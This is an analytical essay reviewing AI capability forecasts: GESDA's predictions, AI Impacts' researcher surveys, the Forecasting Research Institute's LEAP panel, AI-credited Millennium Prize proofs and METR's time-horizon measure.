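The first prediction is that AI will produce long-form videos "indistinguishable from human-made ones". Several groups have tested whether viewers can tell generated clips from real ones. In November 2025, Xue, Qian and colleagues showed 973 American adults 18 silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney (*Sure Enough to Share?*, 2026). The viewers were right 62.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

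Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, compared three ways of generating video. Viewers detected 79% of the clips that a model animated from a still image, but only 43% of those it made from a text prompt. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) collected three judgements on each of about 17,900 videos. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, used silent five-second clips of one person speaking. Runway, which sells a video generator, also ran a study.

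| Study | Real clips judged correctly | Generated clips judged correctly | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarfraz and colleagues | 64% | 57% | about 60% |
| *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* | 71.9% | 60.3% | 66.1% |
| Shykula and colleagues | 76.0% | 52.6% | 64.3% |
| Runway | 58.0% | 56.1% | 57.1% |

People can still tell generated clips from real ones, though not very well, despite the subtitle of Shykula and colleagues' paper, "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore". Their figure of 52.6% looks like chance on its own, but their viewers misjudged only 24% of the real clips, so they were about twice as likely to reject a generated clip as a real one. People do worse against the best commercial systems. In the study of crisis videos, reviewers recognised 68.6% of clips from open-source generators and 52.9% from closed ones.

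This claim is partly met, with two years to go. It is nearly true for short clips, and probably closer to true outside the laboratory, where viewers have not been told that half the clips are fake. But GESDA wrote about long-form video, and a generator has far fewer chances to make a visible mistake in a five-second silent clip than in a film with dialogue.

GESDA also predicted that limited data would hold back new modalities and that developers would turn to synthetic data. The second prediction has already come true. Alibaba trained Qwen3.5-Omni's sound encoder on 40 million hours of recordings paired with text that another Alibaba model had generated. Lin and colleagues used AI to write 112,463 training examples about videos, and training on them raised one model's score on an existing audio-visual test from 37% to 47%. *Generalize LMMs to Versatile Visual Modalities via Fabricated Modality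 Synthesis* (2026) describes a similar approach for unusual types of image.

The prediction of a shortage has held up less well. It was wrong about sound and video, where developers found plenty of recordings and used AI mostly to supply the missing labels and questions. It looks right for touch, smell and much of medicine, because AI can label existing recordings but can't determine, for example, what a gas sensor would have registered in a room without one.

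### The claims for 2033: more modalities and a grasp of physics

GESDA expected AI to work with more modalities in ten years. For general models, this forecast has partly come true ahead of schedule. GESDA's five-year entry mentions text and images as the modalities in use, and by 2026 developers had added sound and video to several general models, but not touch, smell or most scientific measurements. GESDA didn't say how many modalities it expected, so a generous reader could consider the forecast already met.

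GESDA's claim that AI will grasp physical concepts is too vague to judge because it sets no threshold. Google's *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026) credits its Gemini Omni model with a better understanding of gravity, kinetic energy and fluid dynamics, but gives no measurement. Realistic video of pouring water is weak evidence, since a model could reproduce how water looks without being able to predict what happens when someone tilts the glass further. The score of 53.6% in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* suggests some grasp of space and reach, but also many errors. GESDA's claim about "social dynamics" also lacks a threshold.

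### The claims for 2048: new senses, science and understanding

GESDA predicted that specialist systems would use whatever modalities suit their task, including ones beyond the five human senses. Cars with radar and lidar already did this when GESDA made the prediction. Liang gives thermal cameras and systems that use wireless signals to see through walls as further examples.

AI can already analyse very different kinds of scientific data together, as ESM3 and TerraMind do, which meets the first part of GESDA's claim about science. GESDA also expects this to accelerate scientific inquiry, but there is less evidence for that. Liu and colleagues write that combining genetic and protein-structure data "holds promise" for vaccines, and they describe a gap between high expectations of multimodal AI and its limited effect in practice. Science may well speed up by 2048, but crediting multimodal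 analysis would require an estimate of how fast science would have moved with single-modality AI, and GESDA offers no such baseline.

The headline claim is that general AI systems will use multiple data streams to understand the world much as humans do. They already use multiple streams, 22 years before the forecast date. GESDA gave no test for human-like understanding, but the blind tests suggest one modest requirement, which is that a system should point out when an image is missing, as a radiologist would. The evidence from Asadi and colleagues suggests that the leading models of late 2025 usually failed to do this.

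## Surveys of thousands of AI researchers

AI Impacts writes to thousands of researchers and publishes their answers as numbers, whereas GESDA gathers a small group of researchers and turns their discussion into a story. Katja Grace has led AI Impacts' Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with almost the same questions each time.

The 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, had the most respondents. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading venues for AI research. They reached 18,459 working email addresses, and 2,778 people (15%) responded. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", to avoid disproportionately attracting people with strong views about AI risk. Each participant could claim $50.

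These are quick guesses, since the whole survey took a median of about 16 minutes. The opening page of AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) asks people to "just give us your current best guesses". Only 7.6% of respondents in 2023 said they had thought a great deal about when human-level AI would arrive. Grace defends asking them in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the grounds that policymakers have to act on some guess about the future. She thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge, but she advises treating the results as rough estimates.

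### From three answers to one curve

The best-known question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were told to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. They were also told to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption" and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

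Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each set of three, which gives the probability that HLMI has arrived within *t* years as

F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫₀^(t/θ) x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx.

The researchers chose the curve's shape, *k*, and scale, *θ*, to minimize the squared errors at the three points. For example, if someone gives HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50, a curve with *k* = 1.5 and *θ* = 16.9 fits closely, giving 10%, 50% and 88%.

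Not every fit is this good, because a curve with two adjustable numbers generally can't pass through three points. AI Impacts found one respondent who answered 90% within 150 years, but whose fitted curve gave 99.98%. But refitting everyone's answers with curves that match all three points barely changed the combined result.

Grace and colleagues combined the curves by averaging respondents' probabilities for each year. The survey's headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

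| Round | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The last row comes from a survey round that AI Impacts ran in December 2024. It published the results as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* in September 2026, when the answers were more than 18 months old. Portfolio's Hungarian article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that 2,052 people replied to 19,874 invitations, a response rate of 10%, and that the analysis included 1,580 of them after people invited by mistake were removed.

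### Why full automation comes 70 years later

Full automation of labour means that for any occupation, machines could do the work better and more cheaply than people. In 2023, respondents put it 69 years after HLMI, even though the two sound equivalent. A job is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every job.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know why respondents expect full automation so much later than HLMI. One difference is that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would not suffer a major disruption. Perhaps respondents expect a war or another catastrophe to delay automation, but they would have to be very pessimistic for this to explain the gap. In AI Impacts' reanalysis, the chance of full automation reaches 20% in 2051, when the chance of HLMI is over 50%. If the two events are the same, a disruption could explain the gap only if respondents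 gave it at least a 60% chance of happening by then (1 − 0.2/0.5).

The order of the questions probably matters more. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents had to say when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to name an occupation that would be among the last to go. Anyone who has just thought of the hardest job in the world to automate will be in no hurry to say that every job will fall soon. (The most popular category for the last job was "Computer and Mathematical", which includes many of the respondents' own.)

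Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, suggest that some respondents may also have misread the question and thought that full automation required employers to adopt the machines. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make the same mistake in a RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, when they describe the full-automation estimate as requiring "economic deployment", which the question's wording rules out.

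In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi Mowshowitz asks whether respondents really expect AI that does everything better than people to go unused for several generations, and concludes that they are choosing not to think hard about it. He may be right that they haven't thought it through. But each question went to a random subset of respondents, so the 69-year gap is between two averages, and few individuals may expect it.

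The averages also obscure a deep split over full automation. When AI Impacts looked at the individual curves, it found one large group that considered full automation almost impossible by 2100 and another that considered it almost certain. The date of 2116 falls between the two groups' forecasts and represents neither well. The average curve doesn't reach 80% until 2843, partly because some people answered "never", which the analysts recorded as 100 million years.

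AI Impacts suggests treating the two questions as two wordings of one question and pooling the answers. Weighting them equally and using the median instead of the average gives a 50% date of 2073. This may be the fairest single number, but hardly anyone uses it. Of seven papers that cited the 2023 results and gave the date for either question, six gave only the HLMI date.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

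Grace and colleagues also ran an experiment inside the survey. They asked half the respondents how many years it would take for the probability of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. They asked the other half for the probability within three set periods, which were 10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI.

People with consistent beliefs would produce the same curve either way. Instead, the combined curve reached 50% after 17 years among those asked for a year and after 34 years among those asked for a probability. That is the difference between 2040 and 2057. The raw answers show the same doubling:

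| | Asked for a year (median answer) | Asked for a probability (median answer) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | in 5 years | in 10 years |
| 50% chance of HLMI | in 20 years | in 40 years |

The same effect appeared in 2016 and 2022. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so their 2047 estimate gives the two equal weight. One possible explanation for the effect is that people take hints from the numbers in the question. Someone who sees a box for "40 years" may infer that 40 years is a reasonable time to wait for HLMI, while someone asked to name a year has no such hint.

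The 17-year difference between formats is larger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. It can't have caused that shift, because both rounds used both formats. But it does show that researchers hold these beliefs loosely, so 2047 is an imprecise measure of what the field thinks.

### Four tasks and what became of them

The survey also asked about 39 narrower tasks, which are easier to check. Each respondent saw four of them, so each task received about 250 forecasts. In 2023, respondents gave all but six of the tasks at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years. They expected that by 2028 AI would be able to imitate a new song by a particular artist well enough to fool experienced listeners.

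"Feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced labs could do the task within a year if it chose to. A success therefore shows that a task is feasible, but a task no lab has done may also be feasible, since perhaps nobody tried.

**Telephone banking (by 2033).** AI must serve callers as well as human operators do, even with unusual requests, and be no more annoying. Conversational models had most of the necessary abilities by late 2026. Google's newest one also replies quickly, which removes a common annoyance, though fast replies can still be wrong.

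**Video from a new angle (by 2033).** After seeing a short video of a scene, AI must build a 3D model good enough to produce a realistic video from a substantially different angle, such as a walk through the same house by another route. AI video is nearly realistic enough, at least in short clips. But the task also requires the new video to match the actual scene, and a clip can fool viewers even if its kitchen differs from the one in the house.

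The surveyed researchers forecast that by 2040 a machine will be able to install the wiring in a new home, given a one-sentence description and the information an electrician would get. The task requires combining sight, touch and language, and data on touch are still scarce. Apparently no robot had done it by late 2026, which is consistent with the forecast but weak evidence of its accuracy, since 14 years remain.

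**Solving a famous mathematical problem (2050).** This task requires AI to solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, without further human input. It needs none of the senses, but its forecast was the survey's biggest miss. In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, found with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). Alpöge guided the approach for much of the way, so a strict judge might not count it. That judge would find it harder to reject Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), which refutes a central conjecture of theoretical computer science with a core algorithm that Claude found without human input.

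Respondents also expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could solve such a problem. For that gap to have been right, AI would have had to be able to write a bestseller in 2006.

### Was the 13-year shift reasonable?

Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the forecast date for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047. In the previous six years, it had moved by one year. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two forecasts, which gave researchers an obvious reason to change their minds, though they may also have overreacted to the news.

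The 50% date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but the forecast curve is so shallow that a modest change in probability moves this date a long way. The 2022 curve gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2060. A straight line between these points passes through about 33% in 2047, and the 2023 respondents raised that to 50%. A forecaster should make this revision after seeing evidence that is twice as likely if HLMI arrives by 2047 as if it doesn't, and the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the surveys could easily be evidence of that strength.

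The date for full automation moved by 48 years, from 2164 to 2116, which looks even wilder. But the same straight-line estimate gives a 33% chance by 2116 on the 2022 curve, so in terms of probability the two revisions were about the same size. (The real curves bend, so these figures are rough.)

The narrower tasks provide some evidence of overreaction. Their dates moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of the 32 tasks in both rounds moved later. But a task expected in ten years cannot move 13 years earlier, as the date for HLMI did, so it is a little fairer to compare waiting times. The wait for HLMI fell from 38 years to 24, or by more than a third. A task that was ten years away in 2022, and whose date moved one year earlier, was eight years away in 2023, a fall of a fifth. The distant forecast therefore moved more than the near ones, but the difference is smaller than the raw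 dates suggest.

Grace and colleagues compared the 2016 and 2023 forecasts for 18 tasks. The dates for 15 of them had moved later, while the date for HLMI had moved earlier, which is also odd because HLMI includes all 18 tasks. Respondents evidently don't derive their HLMI date from their dates for individual tasks, which leaves more room for mood to affect it.

On the other hand, the largest changes in the forecasts seem to reflect evidence rather than general excitement. The Decoder's *A survey of 2778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community* notes that the expected date for an AI-written bestseller moved from about 2038 to about 2030, while forecasts for proving publishable theorems hardly changed among respondents asked for a year. Chatbots had just become much better at writing but were still poor at mathematics. AI went on to improve at mathematics, which shows the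 limits of such evidence.

The forecast date came forward another five years in 2024. If the 2023 respondents had simply been excited, one might have expected it to move back as the excitement faded. Three revisions in the same direction also suggest that researchers had been too slow to update before 2023. Sarma and colleagues add that prediction markets and models based on computing power have moved toward earlier dates too, and they take the agreement between methods as a stronger signal. I would give this less weight than they do, because the people behind all these forecasts read the same news and often each other's work.

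Different people answered each time, which also complicates the comparison. In 2022, AI Impacts invited a random half of the authors at two conferences, and in 2023 it invited all the authors it could find at six venues. Grace and colleagues found that authors from the original two venues gave nearly the same date for HLMI as the rest, so the added venues don't explain the shift. The respondents' backgrounds can't easily explain it either. People who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than others, so even if they had replaced all the other respondents, the date would not have moved by 13 years.

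But these checks cover only traits that the researchers measured. A boom attracts people who believe in the field and may not have been publishing in 2021, while others leave. Portfolio reports that the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at these venues. The average could have moved by 13 years because everyone revised by 13 years, because a third of researchers revised by 40, or partly because newcomers with early dates replaced people with late ones. Such replacement doesn't involve anyone changing their mind. Even if people did revise their forecasts, judging whether the change was reasonable would require knowing what each person had believed before and which evidence changed their mind. Surveys of new respondents can't show this.

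## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks the same people again

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) can show which individuals have changed their minds, because the Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same people repeatedly. The Institute started the panel in June 2025 as a three-year project. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a panel of 339 experts, whom the Institute chose because policymakers would be likely to consult them. They include heavily cited computer scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy researchers.

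Unlike AI Impacts, LEAP doesn't try to survey a whole field, but its members put in more work. They spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, compared with 16 minutes for AI Impacts' respondents in 2023, and the experts' written explanations averaged 92 words.

About 60 superforecasters answer the same questions. Most of them ranked in the top 2% in some year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, and the rest did very well on a public forecasting site, Good Judgment Open. Neither way of qualifying tested knowledge of AI. The third group is a sample of the public, with 1,022 people in the second wave.

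The Institute sends out a new survey roughly every month, and the tenth closed in July 2026. Most surveys have a theme, such as science, robotics or security, and many ask about both near and distant dates. The second asked what share of US electricity AI would use in 2027, 2030 and 2040, and the tenth asked about life expectancy in 2100. The Institute can learn which panelists are accurate from the near-term questions, without waiting decades for the distant ones to resolve, and it intends to look at what those panelists believe about other topics.

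The panel's answers can also show whether a group is unsure or divided. For quantities such as electricity use, each panelist gives a lower quartile, a median and an upper quartile. Murphy and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and pooled the curves. The variance of a pooled distribution has two parts:

total variance = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means

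The first part comes from each expert's own uncertainty and the second from disagreement among the experts. Across the first three waves, they made up 49% and 51% of the variance. Even if the experts had all agreed on a central forecast, about half of the variance would have remained.

### AGI by 2050

The eighth wave ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026 and asked when AGI would arrive, meaning AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The Forecasting Research Institute uses professionals' performance in 2025 as the standard, so it doesn't rise as people start working with better tools. (A footnote in the Institute's article describes AGI as beating "the top human performance", which is much harder. The forecasts answer the 90th-percentile question.)

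Experts and superforecasters both gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median date was 2050, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065, and the superforecasters' median was 2047. The experts' unconditional forecast is therefore roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065.

These dates are surprisingly late compared with AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, which put HLMI at 2042. HLMI covers physical work and every task, so it should arrive after LEAP's AGI. The wording of the questions may explain the gap. LEAP asks about occupations, and AI Impacts' respondents gave much later dates when asked about occupations than about tasks. LEAP's AGI must also be on sale at a reasonable price, while HLMI need only be feasible. The economists and policy researchers on the panel are probably not the reason, since Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences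 between types of expert in the first three waves.

### The same people nine months later

The Institute has not published the same panelists' earlier answers to the AGI question, so nobody can tell from LEAP whether their AGI dates have moved. The Institute did repeat a first-wave question about how much AI will have affected society by 2040. Panelists divided their probability among the levels of forecaster Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

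The panel first answered in the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026. The table shows the average expected level among people who answered both times, 264 of whom were experts or superforecasters.

| Group | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

An average can rise just because some panel members drop out. If a tenth of the experts had left, and their answers had averaged two levels below everyone else's, the average of those who remained would be 0.20 higher than the original average. This would match the rise in the table exactly, without anyone having changed their mind. The Institute rules this out by comparing only people who answered twice. But this comparison can't show what the missing people now think, and the 264 people in it are only about two-thirds of the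 original experts and superforecasters.

The scale is coarse, so a rise of 0.20 is larger than it sounds. It is equivalent to a panelist moving 20 percentage points of probability up one level, for example from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century". A rise of 0.39 is equivalent to moving 39 points. By comparison, the dramatic-looking 13-year jump in AI Impacts' date for HLMI came from raising the probability for 2047 by roughly 17 points. The share of matched experts who considered "technology of the century" the likeliest level also rose, from 38% to 53%.

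The averages hide a lot of movement in both directions. Between the two waves, 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by more than one level. Some may have drawn opposite conclusions from the same nine months of AI news, but many probably don't have a settled view of what separates a technology of the century from one of the millennium, and would have given a different answer a week later. Two surveys of different people would have shown only the small net rise.

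### Near-term forecasts that events overtook

Some of the panel's short-range forecasts were out of date within days or weeks. In the eighth wave, respondents forecast the longest 80% time horizon any model would reach by the end of 2026. When the survey opened, the longest was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts had expected an increase of 1.9 hours in about eight months, and 1.6 hours of that increase came within three weeks.

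The experts also forecast that the 80% time horizon would reach eight hours in 2030, which is hard to reconcile with their forecast for 2026. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours takes about 1.2 doublings, and so does going from 3.4 to 8. They expected the first 1.2 doublings to take eight months and the next 1.2 to take at least three years. Progress may slow down, but it would be quite a coincidence if it slowed to a quarter of its pace just as the survey's first deadline passed. Superforecasters expected the horizon to reach eight hours in 2028, which implies a much milder slowdown, and the public expected it in 2037.

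The experts' forecast for programming had already missed by more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers the fourth wave, from late 2025. The median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. But a reader of the article pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had solved three between them, so the gap between 14% and 33% was about three problems.

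In the ninth wave, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count because the models had already been released, even though a panelist who had expected governments to start intervening soon was right.

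### The Millennium Prize question

The same difficulty affects the panel's most striking forecast. In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven such problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each. Mathematicians had solved one by 2025. *Wave 2* (2025) reports median expert forecasts of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2040, a quarter of the experts gave 81% or more and another quarter gave 30% or less.

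Panelists with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were "close to solving" one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Others mentioned AI's gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, or argued that mathematics suits AI because it is verifiable and clearly structured.

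Panelists with low forecasts replied that Olympiad problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take an entire career. Many thought the Millennium problems needed new concepts that current AI couldn't produce. One wrote that AI "does not seem to be able to do this sort of creative mathematical work". Another cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that we were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about the problems.

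They also cited the record of one solution in 25 years. If solutions arrive at a constant rate *r*, the chance of at least one within *t* years is 1 − e^(−*rt*). One solution every 25 years implies a 19% chance of another by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040, by anyone, with or without AI. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, objects in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that most of the problems are far older than the prize, with an average age of about 100 years. One solution in 700 problem-years, with six problems left, implies 4% by 2030 and 12% by 2040. The median expert gave a probability well above a strict reading of the record, and so evidently expected AI to make a difference.

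Mayland gave 2%, 40% and 80% for the three dates. Hassabis's statement influenced him most, so his forecast about mathematics depended partly on whether he believed a chief executive. He also reminded himself of Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people may be easy for machines, and the reverse.

AI solved a Millennium problem less than a year after the survey closed. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on September 8, presents an internal system's proof that the equations for fluid motion can develop a singularity in finite time. It includes a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved Navier-Stokes problem* (2026) reports that the work took about 88 hours and was using 10,000 AI agents by the end. The company had tried its system on all six open problems.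 "We didn't expect it to solve any," the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). Press reports had named Navier–Stokes as the problem Hassabis had in mind, so he was right about the problem and only a couple of months off on the date, though a rival company solved it first.

Levent Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on November 20. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean community certified it the next day.

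Neither proof has settled the panel's question. The Forecasting Research Institute counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute does, and Clay requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. If AI only assisted, five specialists must also agree that its contribution was original and important, and that people probably couldn't have produced it without the AI. Both proofs appeared in 2026, so the two-year wait means the 2027 question will almost certainly resolve as "no". The median expert's forecast of 10% would then have an excellent Brier score of 0.01, and the 2% forecast from Mayland, who had read the rules, would have a better one of 0.0004.

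The outcome for 2030 is open. The Clay Mathematics Institute has awarded only one Millennium Prize so far, for the Poincaré conjecture, more than seven years after the proof's publication. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated December 4, calls the Riemann announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" but says the journey to "rigorous human understanding" will be arduous, and it defends the unhurried pace of Clay's evaluations. IBTimes Australia reports that Clay has not decided whether to give Alpöge the prize, because its rules predate AI.

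| Forecast for 2030 | Brier score if Clay recognises a solution by then | Brier score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Median expert, 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Mayland, 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |

If Clay takes until 2031, Mayland will therefore score worse than the median expert, even though he gave AI a better chance and AI produced the proofs four years before the deadline.

The rules also make it hard to say how badly the panel misjudged AI. Many panelists with low forecasts had noticed the two-year wait, and someone who gave 20% for 2030 may have thought a proof quite likely but recognition by then unlikely. The wait can't explain low forecasts for 2040, which left plenty of time for recognition. The quarter of experts who gave 30% or less for that date must have doubted that AI could do the mathematics at all.

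### Inertia or a reasoned view

Panelists answered the AGI and impact questions months before either proof, so they could not have taken the proofs into account in their long-range forecasts. They can fairly be criticized for keeping those forecasts despite what they had seen by the spring of 2026, including several years of benchmark scores above their expectations.

A panelist could have followed all of that and still reasonably kept her date for AGI. LEAP's definition requires AI to master *every* mainly non-physical occupation, so the date depends on the hardest one. Success in programming is a reason to expect AGI sooner only if it is also evidence about the jobs that are hardest to automate. One panelist wrote in 2025 that AI would probably reach superhuman performance in "formal closed-system domains like math, code", but that reasoning about "the messy open world" would probably need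 new architectures. The two proofs are what this panelist predicted, so they are no reason for her to expect AGI sooner.

Other answers from the second wave support the same conclusion. The Institute asked what share of panelists would consider various weaknesses serious in 2030. Experts' median answer was 30% for shallow reasoning and 20% for poor long-term memory, but 50% for a limited ability to generalise and 55% for metacognition, which includes a system's awareness of what it doesn't know. They already expected AI's reasoning to improve a lot, so evidence that it had improved shouldn't have changed their forecasts much. Suppose a panelist gives AGI a 40% chance by 2050 and considers some new result 1.2 times as likely if AGI is coming by then as if it isn't. She should raise her forecast to 44%. If she considers the result twice as likely, she should raise it to 57%.

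Mayland offers a different reason for caution, comparing AI to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly. Capabilities build up in the laboratory, while regulation and manufacturing delay their use. He therefore forecast that driverless cars would provide 2.2% of US ride-hailing trips in 2027, compared with the median expert's 7.3%. The argument supports modest forecasts of AI's impact on society by 2040, but it gives much less support to a late AGI date, because LEAP's definition requires AGI only to be on sale, not widely used.

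Panelists also think the next few years matter. In the ninth wave, the median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. In the tenth, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, panelists forecast a US life expectancy in 2100 of 85 years after slow progress and 95 after rapid progress, but their forecasts of global life satisfaction barely differed between scenarios. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) argues that the original "slow" scenario already described something close to AGI. If the later version is similar, panelists were comparing two scenarios of fast progress, and the gaps between their forecasts may understate how much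 the pace of progress matters.

A panelist can believe that the rate of AI progress to 2030 matters enormously and still change her forecast only slightly after a surprising result, because she may learn little about that rate from any one result. If a benchmark score leads her to shift 10 percentage points of probability from slow progress to rapid progress, and she shares the median expert's 8-point gap in the chance of catastrophe by 2100 between those scenarios, her overall estimate of that chance rises by only 0.8 points (0.1 × 8).

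But this defence is weaker when the errors are repeatedly in the same direction. A well-calibrated forecaster should be too high about as often as too low. The panel was too low on programming, and AI had nearly reached the panel's forecast for time horizons before the survey closed. The Institute's earlier research had also found experts and superforecasters too low on three benchmarks. These results suggest a tendency to underestimate AI, although they cover only a few related questions and the Institute may be more inclined to write about dramatic misses. The forecast of eight hours in 2030 suggests the same tendency, and the difficulty of automating whole occupations can't explain it because the forecast concerns a benchmark.

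Several panelists gave low forecasts on the mathematics question because they thought that current AI systems were incapable of deep creativity and that only "entirely new architectures" could change this. If they put AGI at 2050 or later for the same reason, they should now expect it sooner, unless they think OpenAI and Anthropic have found such an architecture. The panelist who worried about the messy open world can keep her date. LEAP records each person's explanations alongside their forecasts, so the Institute could repeat the AGI question and check whether panelists who doubted AI's creativity change their dates more than those who worried about the open world. If neither group changes its dates, inertia would be the better explanation.

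## The time-horizon trend and what happens when it is extended

In the spring of 2026, LEAP's experts expected AI's 80% time horizon to reach eight hours in 2030. Other forecasters instead take METR's chart of past time horizons, which looks like a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and extend the line. Anyone can reproduce such a forecast, and it needs few assumptions, but small changes to those assumptions change the forecast a lot.

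### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues (2025) proposed the time-horizon measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) describe how METR applied it to 228 software tasks, the longest of which take a person about 30 hours. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the answer.

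METR first times software engineers on each task, typically over about four attempts, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (If the successes took one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours.) For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid timing, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate.

METR then runs each AI model on the tasks, usually several times, and records how often it succeeds. How long the AI takes doesn't count. For each AI model, METR fits a curve that gives the probability *p* of success on a task that takes a person *t* minutes:

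ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

A more capable model has a higher α, and β measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, which is 2^(α/β) minutes. The 80% horizon is 2^((α − 1.39)/β) minutes, because ln(0.8/0.2) is 1.39.

A model's 50% and 80% time horizons can differ widely. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. These figures imply a β of about 0.4, so each doubling of task length cuts the model's odds of success by about a third. On the same curve, the model would complete a fifth of tasks lasting 51 hours, although METR had no tasks that long.

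METR (2026) warns that the 20% and 80% horizons are not fully independent of the 50% horizon, because the curve has only two adjustable numbers. If an AI model gets better at very long tasks and stays the same at short ones, its curve flattens and its 80% horizon can fall.

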